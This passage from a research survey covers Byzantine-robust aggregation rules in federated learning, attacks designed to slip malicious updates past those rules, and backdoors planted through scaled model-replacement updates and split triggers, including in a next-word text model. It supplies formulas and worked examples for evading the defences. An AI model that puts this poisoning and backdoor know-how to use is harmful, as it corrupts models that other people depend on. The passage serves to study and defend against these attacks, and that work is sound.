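The server could instead adopt the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two attackers can defeat this rule. Suppose five honest clients send 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6 for a model with one parameter. One attacker sends −20 and the other sends −2.43, which is the average of all seven updates. The average always has the smallest total squared distance to the updates, so the server adopts −2.43.

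Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire, ignores distant updates when it scores each client. With n clients, of which up to f are Byzantine, the score is

s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates Vⱼ closest to Vᵢ

The server adopts the update with the lowest score. If there is a tie, the client with the lowest number wins.

Suppose that both attackers now send −5. With n = 7 and f = 2, each score covers the three closest updates.

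| Update | Three closest updates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.3 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 1.0, 0.6, 1.3 | 0.26 |
| 1.0 | 0.9, 1.3, 0.6 | 0.26 |
| 1.3 | 1.0, 1.6, 0.9 | 0.34 |
| 1.6 | 1.3, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.94 |
| −5 (each attacker) | −5, 0.6, 0.9 | 66.17 |

If the clients are numbered in the order of the table, Krum returns 0.9. The average of the honest clients is 1.08, while the average of all seven is −0.66. Krum scores each client here by its distances to three neighbours. The two attackers are close to each other, but each attacker's score must also include its distances to two honest clients. Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, which guarantees that every attacker has at least two honest clients among the neighbours used in its score.

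Blanchard and colleagues' attackers can collude, and they know the rule and everyone's updates. The proof assumes that the honest updates are independent draws from one distribution whose mean is the true gradient g. It also requires that

η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖, where η(n, f)² = 2 · ( n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2) )

Here d is the number of parameters, and √d · σ is the typical distance between an honest update and g. If the condition holds, then on average Krum's output points less than 90° away from g, so training moves in a useful direction.

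The condition is strict. With seven clients, two of them attackers, η is about 7.3, so honest updates must typically differ from the true gradient by no more than about a seventh of its length. If the true gradient in the example is 1.08, that limit is about 0.15, but the honest values have a standard deviation of about 0.34. The theorem therefore does not cover this case, although Krum did choose an honest update.

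Clients can reduce σ by calculating each gradient from more examples, but halving it takes four times as many. Near a minimum, the gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise remains, so the condition eventually fails. Blanchard and colleagues' convergence result also needs further assumptions about the loss, and they interpret it as a guarantee that training reaches a nearly flat region. There, attackers can use the noise to bias the server's choice.

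Krum uses only one client's update per round. MultiKrum averages the m updates with the lowest scores, and practitioners generally prefer it. The 2017 paper left open whether this version was provably robust, and Bareilles and colleagues published the first proof in February 2026. They measure a rule F by its robustness coefficient:

κ* = the largest possible value of ‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² / ( (1/(n − f)) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² )

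The sum runs over any n − f clients that might be the honest ones, and x̄ is the average of their updates. The coefficient measures the rule's squared error relative to the spread of the honest clients' updates. No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f).

With 100 clients and 10 attackers, that minimum is 0.125. The new bounds put Krum's coefficient between about 1.2 and 6.6, and MultiKrum's, with m = 90, between 0.5 and 2.6. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) had given an upper bound of 6.75 for Krum. The ranges overlap, so the bounds do not prove that MultiKrum is better in this case, but the experiments cited by Bareilles and colleagues favour it. The coefficient does not require IID data, but the error it allows grows as the honest clients' updates differ more.

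### Median and trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values for each parameter k:

gₖ = median(x₁ₖ, …, xₙₖ)

The trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest fraction β of the values and averages the rest:

gₖ = (1 / ((1 − 2β)n)) · Σ x, summed over the remaining values

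The seven updates in the Krum example have a median of 0.9. Trimming two values from each end leaves 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, whose mean is 0.83. This removes both attackers' updates, but also the honest 1.3 and 1.6.

Yin and colleagues asked how close the trained model gets to the best possible one. Let α be the share of Byzantine clients and N the number of examples that each client holds. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of parameters, the error for strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) losses is at most

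median: α/√N + 1/√(nN) + 1/N
trimmed mean: α/√N + 1/√(nN), if β is proportional to α

The term α/√N is the error the attackers cause, and 1/√(nN) is the ordinary error from having only nN examples. Yin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid these two terms. The median has an extra 1/N term because the gradients may be skewed, and this term matters when clients have little data. With 100 clients, 10% of them Byzantine, and 100 examples each, all three terms are 0.01. With 25 examples each, the first two are 0.02 and the third is 0.04.

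Both results assume that all clients' data come from the same distribution. The median result also assumes that gradients have bounded variance and skewness. The trimmed-mean result assumes that extreme gradient values are exponentially rare, and the defender must choose a β of at least α and less than one half. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, Yin and colleagues prove only that the gradient becomes correspondingly small at some point in training.

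The number of parameters is a more serious obstacle. The median theorem requires

α + √( d · log(…) / ((1 − α)n) ) + 0.4748 · S/√N < 1/2

where S limits the skewness and the logarithm grows slowly with the amount of data. In practice, this means that there must be more than four times as many clients as parameters, which rules out almost any neural network. The trimmed mean has no such condition, but its full error bound grows in proportion to d. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) adds that, without the assumptions about skewness or extreme values, both rules can be worse than the best possible estimator by a factor of √d. For a model with a million parameters, that factor is 1,000.

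In one experiment, Yin and colleagues divided MNIST at random among 40 machines and changed every label y on two of them to 9 − y. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with plain averaging, but only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. This was an easy test, because the honest machines had similar data and the attackers trained normally on wrong labels instead of designing their updates.

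### Bulyan

Krum compares updates by their total distance, which becomes a weakness when a model has many parameters. Suppose honest updates differ by about 0.01 in each of a million parameters. The distance between any two is then about 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. An attacker can send the honest average for every parameter except one, make that one wrong by 7, and still be only about 10 away from each honest update. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, show that for ordinary (Euclidean) distance, the error an attacker can hide in one parameter grows at least as fast as √d, where d is the number of parameters. In a neural network, an attacker can use this error to steer training towards a poor model even if training converges.

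A median would catch the one wrong parameter. Bulyan, their own rule, therefore uses both methods:

1. Apply Krum, move the chosen update to a selection set, and repeat with the remaining updates until the set contains n − 2f of them.
2. For each parameter, find the median of the selected values and average the n − 4f values closest to it.

Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 clients to tolerate f attackers, so it needs at least 11 to tolerate two. With 11 clients, Krum selects seven updates, and the server averages three of their values for each parameter. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the attackers' margin in any one parameter shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, training converged as if only honest gradients had contributed, provided clients used large enough batches.

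| Rule | Limit on Byzantine clients | Most tolerated out of 100 | Assumptions about honest clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 2f + 2 < n | 48 | IID updates, little noise relative to the gradient |
| Median | Less than half, minus a margin | 49 at best | IID data, limited variance and skewness |
| Trimmed mean | f/n ≤ β < 1/2 | 49 at best | IID data, extreme gradients very rare |
| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 24 | IID updates, limited noise |

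These limits apply to the clients in each round, and a cross-device server draws a new random sample of clients every round. If 10% of phones are malicious and the server picks 50 per round, it will pick five malicious phones on average. Bulyan tolerates up to 11 out of 50, so its guarantee does not apply in the roughly three rounds per 1,000 that contain 12 or more.

### Honest clients with unusual data

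*A Little Is Enough* (2019) attacked these rules with small changes hidden in the normal variation between clients. According to the paper, all the defences published by then assumed that clients' data was IID, which is not true of data from phones and hospitals.

Suppose five phones all send honest updates. For one parameter, four send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the fifth sends −3 because its owner writes in a minority language. The average is 0.24, but the median is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the fifth phone sent −300 or any other value below 1.0. The model therefore learns almost nothing about the minority language from the fifth phone's updates to this parameter, however many rounds the phone joins.

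*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which no client is unusual. An odd number of clients each send +1 or −1, split as evenly as possible. The average is close to 0, but Krum and the median both return +1 or −1, which does not represent the clients as a group.

They also trained on an imbalanced version of MNIST with 20 clients and no attackers. When the clients had similar data, the median reached 97.7% accuracy and Krum 98.0%. When the clients' data differed (non-IID), the median fell to 80.4% and Krum to 89.9%, while plain averaging stayed at 98.8%. The models trained with robust rules had in effect learned only the two or three most common digits. Attackers can make this worse just by copying one honest client. In a test with five attackers among 25 clients, this reduced Krum's accuracy to 37%.

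As a remedy, Karimireddy and colleagues propose mixing the updates before applying a robust rule. The server shuffles the clients, divides them into buckets of s clients, averages the updates in each bucket, and passes the averages to Krum or the median. In the example with +1 and −1, about half of all buckets of two average 0, so the median usually returns 0.

Bucketing reduces the variance between honest inputs by a factor of s, but one attacker contaminates a whole bucket, so the Byzantine share can grow by the same factor. If two of 20 clients are malicious, buckets of two leave ten inputs, up to two of them contaminated, and the share rises from 10% to as much as 20%. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, with a suitable s, the expected squared error of Krum or the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates) is at most proportional to δρ², where δ is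 the Byzantine share of clients and ρ² limits the expected squared distance between two honest updates. With bucketing, Krum tolerates a Byzantine share of less than a quarter, and the geometric median less than half. For the coordinate-wise median, the bound also grows with d.

Bucketing does little for the phone with the minority language. If the server allows for one attacker among the five phones, it can use buckets of two, which gives three buckets. The unusual phone affects only one bucket, and the other two outweigh it. The server could put all five phones in one bucket and recover the true average, but a single attacker could then control the result. *Fixing by Mixing* combines each update with its nearest neighbours instead of a random group. Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that, with attackers present, differences between honest clients can make it impossible to reach the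 exact optimum. It remains possible if the differences are mild or the model is large enough to fit all the clients' data.

### Momentum and centred clipping

The same three researchers considered attackers who return every round. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that attackers can coordinate across rounds and eventually ruin training, even if the rule limits their influence in each round. Their remedy has two parts. First, each client sends a running average of its gradients, called momentum, instead of only the latest one:

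mₖ ← μ · mₖ + (1 − μ) · gₖ

With μ = 0.9, noise that is independent from round to round eventually shrinks by a factor of about 4.4, which leaves attackers less variation to hide in. Lasting differences between clients, such as the language their owners write in, do not average out.

The second part is centred clipping. The server starts from a reference point v, such as the previous round's result, and limits how far each client can pull the new result away from it:

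v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

No client can move the result by more than τ/n. In the five-phone example, with v = 1.0 and τ = 1, the server shortens the unusual phone's difference from −4 to −1, and the result is 0.84. The phone still has some influence, unlike with the median, but an attacker who sent −300 would have the same influence. In the MNIST test without attackers, centred clipping kept its accuracy of 98.8% when the data became non-IID. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) circumvented centred clipping with an attack that uses the momentum the server broadcasts.

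Momentum also requires clients to keep an average of their earlier gradients and to take part often enough for that average to be useful. This is realistic for a group of hospitals, but not for phones that take part only once.

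## 2019 to 2026: malicious updates that look like honest ones

Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan limit the influence of updates that lie far from the rest. From 2019, researchers designed attacks that keep malicious updates close to the honest ones, so that they are hard to distinguish from the normal variation among honest updates.

In the Krum example, five honest clients send 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6, and Krum rejects the two attackers when they send −5. If both send 0.7 instead, the three updates closest to each attacker's are the other attacker's 0.7 and the honest 0.6 and 0.9, so each attacker's update scores 0 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The lowest honest score is 0.09, for the client at 0.9. Krum therefore returns 0.7, although the honest average is 1.08.

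| Both attackers send | Plain average | Krum | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.66 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.87 |

When the attackers send 0.7, the plain average comes closest to 1.08, because five honest updates dilute two that are only slightly wrong. Krum's result is furthest away because it uses a single client's update. An error of this size in one parameter would do little harm in one round, but attackers can shift every parameter in every round.

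### A shift within the honest spread

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) calculated how large such a shift can be. For each parameter, their attackers estimate the average μ and the standard deviation σ of the honest values, and they all send

μ + zσ

The shift can equally go downwards. In the example, 0.7 is about 1.1 standard deviations below the honest average. With n clients, m of them malicious, the attackers choose z as follows:

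s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m
φ(z) = (n − m − s)/(n − m)

Here s is the number of honest clients the attackers need to form a majority, and φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below μ + zσ. The second equation sets z so that about s honest clients send higher values than the attackers do. The attackers and these clients together form a majority, so the median cannot be lower than the attackers' value.

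With 50 clients and 24 attackers, s is 2, so the attackers need two of the 26 honest clients to lie further out than they do. That makes φ(z) 24/26, or 92%, and z about 1.43. With only 10 attackers, they need 16 of the 40 honest clients, so φ(z) is 60% and z falls to about 0.25. The preprint of *A Little Is Enough* divided by n instead of n − m, which gave a z of 1.75 in the first case. That version treats the attackers' values as if they also followed the normal distribution. A conference reviewer of the paper restated the formula with only the honest clients in the denominator.

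If all clients' data come from the same distribution, the attackers can estimate μ and σ by training honestly on their own data, without seeing anyone else's updates. Another reviewer pointed out that the paper did not make clear whether the attackers in its experiments could see other clients' updates.

To test whether such small shifts matter, *A Little Is Enough* first moved every client's parameters by half a standard deviation in each round, which cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 59.6% to 28.4%. The main experiments split the training data between 51 clients. When about 20% of them were malicious and shifted their parameters by one standard deviation, the network lost 66% of its accuracy with Krum, 52% with Bulyan and 45% with the trimmed mean, compared with 28% with plain averaging. With Krum, the network lost a third of its accuracy even when only 5% of clients were malicious.

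These shifts were larger than the formula's limit, a z of about 0.28 for 10 attackers among 51 clients, so attackers evidently do not need to control the median to do harm. Against Krum, they only need one of their updates to be selected. Bulyan's first step can raise their share from 12 of 51 updates to 12 of the 27 it keeps.

Switching to plain averaging doesn't help, because one client can then ruin the model by sending −300. The paper suggests that the attackers have one client do this in case the server uses plain averaging, while the others send the small shift.

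One reviewer asked whether the result was a tautology, since any defence may fail when its assumptions don't hold. The attack shows that this happens in ordinary training, where honest updates often vary too much for the robust rules to work as intended. Another reviewer noted that the paper had overlooked DRACO, a defence that recovers the correct result whatever the attackers send. However, DRACO has several machines repeat the same computation, which isn't possible in federated learning.

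### Reversing the direction

Many proofs for robust rules bound the distance between the server's result and the true gradient. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) argued in *Fall of Empires* that direction matters more. Training makes progress only if the two vectors have a positive inner product, meaning they point less than 90° apart. For a single parameter, the two values must have the same sign. Near the end of training the true gradient is close to zero, so a result can be very close to it and still have the wrong sign.

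Suppose three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which is an honest client's value and only 0.2 from the honest average, but it moves the parameter the wrong way. In general, attackers who make up just under half of the clients can force the median to the lowest honest value by sending lower values. Xie and colleagues prove that the median then has the wrong sign on average if the true gradient is smaller than σ/√(h − 1), where h is the number of honest clients and σ is the standard deviation of their values.

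Attackers must send smaller values to get past Krum. Suppose six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers all send −0.1. Each attacker's score is 0.0244, while the best honest score is 0.0304. Krum selects the update with the lowest score, so it returns −0.1, although the honest average is 0.22.

*Fall of Empires* tested both attacks on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients. The attackers knew the honest gradients and sent the average of those gradients multiplied by −ε. The median failed against 12 attackers at ε = 0.1 and ε = 10. Krum failed against 11 attackers when ε was 1 or less, but withstood them at ε = 10. The theorem for Krum requires more than 20 honest clients at ε = 1, and the experiment had only 14, so the attack can work where the proof does not apply. However, 11 or 12 attackers out of 25 is close to the most that either rule is meant to tolerate.

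Xie and colleagues also explain why earlier tests missed the problem. Yin and colleagues tested the median against attackers that trained on wrong labels, which probably produced values on both sides of the honest ones. Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against a reversed gradient, but scaled it up so much that Krum could easily reject it.

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes the attacks from *A Little Is Enough* and *Fall of Empires* in the same form, ḡ + ζa, where ḡ is an estimate of the true gradient. For *A Little Is Enough*, a is the negative of the standard deviation in each parameter. For the *Fall of Empires* attack, called inner product manipulation, a is −ḡ. With ζ = 1.1, the attackers then send −0.1ḡ, a short vector that points in the opposite direction to ḡ.

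Both attacks work better when honest updates are noisy, and clients can reduce that noise with momentum. Karimireddy and colleagues found that centred clipping gave good accuracy even without momentum, for clipping limits from 0.1 to 1,000.

### Attacks fitted to the rule

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, had the attackers optimise against the aggregation rule itself. In each round, the attackers estimate the model w that the server would compute without an attack, and the direction sⱼ (+1 or −1) in which each parameter j would move. They then choose their updates to

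maximise Σ sⱼ · (wⱼ − w′ⱼ)

where w′ is the model that the server computes with the malicious updates included. Against Krum, the attackers move every parameter by the same amount in the wrong direction, and reduce that amount until Krum selects one of their updates.

In the seven-client example, this leads both attackers to send 0.6. Krum then returns 0.6, the lowest result that two attackers can force. If they send anything lower, the honest client at 0.6 always scores better than they do. With many parameters, attackers have more freedom, because they can combine small errors that no honest client makes all at once.

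The attack raised the error rate of a neural network trained on MNIST with Krum from 11% to 75%. Ordinary data poisoning had limited success against the same aggregation rules. The theoretical error bounds for the median and trimmed mean still hold during the attack, but they leave out constants, so errors of 1/√N and 100/√N satisfy the same bound even though the larger error may make a useful model useless.

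Fang and colleagues assumed that the attackers control fewer than half of the devices. In the full-knowledge setting, the attackers know every client's data and model. The researchers considered this unrealistic and used it to estimate the worst case. In the partial-knowledge setting, the attackers know only what is on the devices they control. Attackers who don't know the server's aggregation rule can design their attack against a different rule, and it often still works to some degree.

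The researchers also tried two defences that require validation data on the server. One discards updates that raise the model's error rate on those data, and the other discards those that raise its loss. The loss-based defence worked better. It stopped attacks designed for the trimmed mean but was ineffective against those designed for Krum.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, added attacks that do not depend on the server's rule. The attackers all send the same update v = ḡ + γp, where ḡ is the average of the honest updates they know and p is a harmful direction, such as the reverse of ḡ. They choose the largest γ that satisfies one of two conditions:

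Min-Max: maxᵢ ‖v − gᵢ‖ ≤ maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖
Min-Sum: Σᵢ ‖v − gᵢ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖²

Here gᵢ and gⱼ are honest updates. Min-Max keeps the malicious update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum keeps the malicious update's total squared distance to the honest updates no larger than the largest such total for an honest update. In the seven-client example, the honest values range from 0.6 to 1.6, so a Min-Max attacker can go as low as 0.6, which is 1.0 below the highest honest value. The honest client at 1.6 has the largest total squared distance, 1.94, so a Min-Sum attacker can go as low as 0.56.

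If a server filters updates by maximum distance and sets its threshold high enough to accept every honest update, it also accepts the Min-Max update. To catch the attackers, it must either exclude some honest clients too or check for something other than distance, such as several nearly identical updates. Attackers can make these copies harder to detect by adding a little noise to each.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report that their attacks reduced accuracy 1.5 to 60 times as much as earlier ones. The ratio can be very large where the earlier attack did almost nothing, so it is a poor guide to the absolute damage. Their defence, divide-and-conquer, repeatedly takes a random sample of the parameters, finds the direction in which the updates vary most, and discards the updates furthest along it. This is much like spectral signatures, but applied to updates instead of training examples. They report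 that it was 2.5 to 12 times as resilient as existing rules.

Newer aggregation rules often clip long updates, filter out suspicious ones, or do both. By 2024, researchers had developed a general optimisation framework for attacking these rules. The attacker treats the server's clipping and filtering steps as constraints and solves for the most harmful update that satisfies them, with a separate version for each rule. In tests on several datasets and under several threat models, these attacks broke rules that were then state of the art. Koh and colleagues had used the same approach against dataset filters six years earlier.

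### Attacks that change between rounds

In most of these attacks, malicious clients coordinate only within a round, so their updates in one round may partly cancel those in the next. In *PoisonedFL* (2024), the attackers avoid this by choosing a random direction at the start, with a plus or minus sign for every parameter, and pushing the model that way in every round. They vary the size of the push to get past the server's defence. Even if a robust rule weakens each update, the remaining errors add up. The attackers need no information about honest clients' data or updates.

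Attackers can also pause their poisoning. In the threat model of *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), each malicious client decides independently in every round whether to send a poisoned update or an honest one. Sending honest updates helps it gain trust with servers that keep a record of each client. The number of poisoned updates also changes from round to round, which causes problems for defences that assume it stays constant. The table lists the weaknesses that Zhang and colleagues identify in existing defences.

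| Approach | Examples | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold or assumed number of attackers | Krum, trimmed mean, Bulyan | Removes honest updates in quiet rounds or misses poison in busy ones |
| Split into two clusters and trust the larger | MODEL, DPFLA | Discards honest updates in quiet rounds and trusts the attackers if they are the majority |
| Clusters based on density | FLAME, FedMP | Scattered honest updates look like outliers, while tightly grouped poison looks trustworthy |
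| Comparison with trusted data on the server | FLTrust, FLShield, Zeno | Performs much worse when attackers vary their behaviour |

A two-cluster defence can do harm even when nobody attacks. If the server receives only the honest updates 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6, k-means separates 1.3 and 1.6 from the rest. The server discards them as the smaller cluster and averages the other three, which gives 0.83 instead of the 1.08 it would get from all five.

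EnCAgg, the defence that Zhang and colleagues propose, relies on at least two clients that the server knows to be honest:

1. Project all updates onto the two directions in which they vary most.
2. Use the distance between two known honest clients to decide how close updates must be to belong to the same cluster.
3. Find the honest cluster and set aside isolated updates for a second check.
4. Generate artificial points around the edge of the honest cluster. These can connect it to honest updates that lie a little further out.
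5. Cluster everything again and average only the real updates in the honest cluster.

The fourth step is meant to protect honest clients with unusual data. Zhang and colleagues tested EnCAgg on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and MIND, a news-recommendation dataset. They report that it consistently outperformed the defences they compared it with, whether the share of malicious clients was low or high.

The method assumes that malicious updates usually differ from honest ones by more than honest ones differ from each other. Min-Max attackers choose their updates to avoid this difference. The threat model also assumes that attackers do not know the server's aggregation method. An adaptive attacker who knew it might place updates just outside the honest cluster, where the artificial points could connect them to it. A group of hospitals might be able to vouch for a few members, but a company that trains on anonymous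 phones would find it harder to identify clients that are certain to be honest.

### How many clients an attacker can control

Experiments with these attacks typically give the attackers a fifth or more of the clients. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, who designed Min-Max and Min-Sum, joined two Google researchers to argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that this is unrealistic. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million phones.

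They proposed much lower limits for systems that train on phones. An attacker who can only poison data might reach 0.1% of clients. They set the limit at 0.01% for attackers who send manipulated updates, because that requires breaking into the device. They estimated a phone costs about $25, and the attacker would also have to unlock it, evade security checks and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app. Engineers with that much access could make money more directly by stealing login details or committing bank fraud. An insider at the company might reach far more phones, but would probably also control the server, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

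At such low shares, attackers have almost no room for small shifts. With one attacker among 50 clients, the formula from *A Little Is Enough* gives a φ(z) of 24/49, just under one half, so z is practically zero. If 0.01% of phones are malicious and the server picks 50 per round, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also strengthened the attacks before testing them. Their data poisoners used more wrongly labelled data, while their model poisoners trained the model to increase its loss, then adjusted the length of the update to get past the server's rule. The table gives accuracy under plain averaging for handwritten characters (FEMNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10) and shopping records (Purchase).

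| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper concludes that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. Its data-poisoning results support this, but its model-poisoning results do not. One malicious client in 10,000 lowered the FEMNIST model's accuracy by ten percentage points, and the paper calls even a smaller drop, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, significant for a production system. It also reports that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule that deployed applications used at the time.

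Norm-bounding, a simple defence, shortens any update longer than a set limit, like centred clipping with a reference point of zero. This stops an attacker who appears in one round out of 200 from making up for the other 199 with one enormous update. Even with 1% of clients malicious, neither kind of poisoning reduced accuracy under the robust rules by more than one percentage point in most settings, and norm-bounding protected the model about as well as more complicated rules. Limiting how many examples each client may contribute was also highly effective against data poisoning. However, norm-bounding requires the server to check the length of each update, which basic secure aggregation prevents.

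The main reply is that one compromised member can be a large share of a small federation, such as 10% of the clients when ten hospitals train a model together. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning was completely ineffective in federations of organisations, even with plain averaging. They did not consider model poisoning a major risk there, because the members have contracts with each other and professionals maintain their software. Unlike the data-poisoning result, this is a judgement about institutions. A contract gives a hospital a reason to behave honestly, but it doesn't stop an intruder who has taken over the hospital's server.

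Attackers can also get around the low limits by using fake clients. Fang and colleagues had already allowed for an attacker who registers fake devices instead of breaking into real ones. In 2022, Cao and Gong published an attack in which each fake client pulls the model towards a random one. *PoisonedFL* also suits fake clients, since they have no real data from which to estimate honest updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that production systems already keep out large numbers of fake accounts, and argued that a company that can't do this should fix the problem before using federated learning.

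Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how well a system can verify its clients and how many it has. At $25 per phone, the phones alone would cost $2.5 million to control 0.01% of a billion clients, but about $25,000 to control 1% of clients for an app with 100,000 users. A limit that is realistic for Google's keyboard may be far too low for a small company.

*Back to the Drawing Board* also tested only attacks meant to lower the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor attacker wants to keep accuracy high, so these results cannot show how many clients an attacker must control to plant a backdoor.

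## 2018 to 2026: backdoors planted through federated learning

A drop in accuracy can reveal an attack meant to damage a model's overall performance, but a backdoor leaves accuracy on clean data almost unchanged. Checking updates against validation data, as in the defences that Fang and colleagues tried, catches a backdoor only if the data include the trigger. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* that the defender often doesn't know in advance which behaviour the attacker wants.

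Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, planted semantic backdoors, which are triggered by something that can occur naturally in the input, such as a green car or the opening words of a sentence. Nobody has to alter the input when the model is in use, for example by adding a sticker or a pattern of pixels.

### Model replacement

A client that only trains on poisoned data has little influence, because the server averages its update with many honest ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that the client can make up for this by enlarging the update. Suppose the server averages 100 clients equally and one parameter currently has the value 2. The attacker has trained a model with a backdoor in which this parameter is 3. If the attacker sends the difference, +1, the average moves by only 0.01. If the attacker sends +100, the average moves by 1 and the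 parameter ends up near 3, provided that the honest updates roughly cancel out. Doing this for every parameter replaces the whole model in one round. In general, the attacker sends

γ(X − G), where γ = n/η

Here G is the current model, X is the attacker's model, n is the number of clients and η is the server's learning rate. The server adds up the updates it receives and multiplies the sum by η/n, which cancels γ. An attacker who doesn't know n or η can raise γ a little each round and watch how the model responds. Honest updates cancel each other out most when training is nearly finished, so backdoors planted late lasted much longer than those planted in the first rounds.

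In a CIFAR-10 test with γ = 100, the attacker wanted the model to classify cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes or stood in front of a striped wall. Only the attacker had training images of such cars. One scaled update from one client immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without affecting accuracy on ordinary images. Poisoning the data without scaling the update did not plant the backdoor in one round. When attackers could take part in more than one round, those who controlled 1% of clients did as well as data poisoners who controlled 20%.

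The other test used posts by about 80,000 Reddit users to train a model that predicts the next word. The attacker wanted it to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", for example. With eight malicious clients, the average success rate was 50%. Data poisoning alone needed at least 400 clients. (The paper gives 400 in one place and 2.5% of clients, or about 2,000, in another.)

After the attack, honest clients' updates gradually overwrite the backdoor. The backdoor for green cars faded faster than the one for striped walls, probably because green cars look more like the honest clients' images. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made backdoors last longer by training the malicious model with a low learning rate, which keeps it close to the current shared model.

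An update 100 times the normal size is easy to spot if the server can see individual updates. The attacker can therefore include the risk of detection in the training loss:

α · (loss on ordinary and backdoor examples) + (1 − α) · (how unusual the model looks to the server's detector)

Krum made the attack easier. Because it doesn't average the updates, the attacker doesn't need to scale theirs and only has to submit a backdoored model that is close to the current one. The median protected against model replacement, but it lowered the word-prediction model's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even when nobody attacked.

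### Norm clipping

Sun and colleagues, three of whom worked at Google, tested a simpler remedy, norm clipping, which Shejwalkar and colleagues later called norm-bounding. With a limit of M, an update Δ becomes

Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/M)

In the example with 100 clients, suppose M is 1 and honest updates are about that long. Clipping reduces the attacker's update from 100 to 1, so the update moves the average by 0.01, no more than an honest client's. An attacker who joins every round can still move the average by 0.01 in the same direction each time. After 100 rounds, the total is as large as one successful replacement, unless honest updates push the other way.

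Sun and colleagues used handwriting from 3,383 people, treating each person as one client, and picked 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s by certain writers as 1s. Unlike Bagdasaryan and colleagues, they let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted images, which helped to undo the backdoor. The attacker knew M, the limit on the size of an update, and trained a malicious model close enough to the current one that its update stayed within M even after scaling.

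Most honest updates had a norm below 2. With one attacker in every round, limiting the norm to 3 largely stopped the backdoor and hardly affected ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little random noise to each parameter helped. Sun and colleagues call this combination weak differential privacy, because the noise is too small to provide the privacy guarantee of full differential privacy. Even without a defence, the attack was much less effective when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious.

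Clipping was less effective on other data. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reproduces the handwriting test, where a clipping limit of 5 with added noise reduced the attack's success rate from about 88% to 16%. On Reddit comments, a limit of 10 left the rate at 60–70%. On tweets, a limit of 15 left it at 43%, and adding noise reduced it only to 35%. Because the limits differ, these figures do not show that text is harder to protect. A server still has to choose a limit for each task without knowing what the attacker will do.

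Bagdasaryan and colleagues had also tested clipping with noise. Their attack still worked for some sentences when attackers made up 5% of the clients in a round, and settings strict enough to stop it also made the model much less accurate. Sun and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker who expected to take part in later rounds might find a better strategy than the ones they tried.

### Splitting the trigger

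In 2020, Chulin Xie and colleagues published the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which splits a trigger among several clients. Each client trains on images with one piece of the trigger, such as one of four short bars, and the attacker later shows the model all four. According to *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), Xie and colleagues reported that DBA was more effective, lasted longer and was harder to detect than a single-attacker version that used the whole trigger. DBA became a standard test for federated defences, and many later attacks also divided the trigger among clients.

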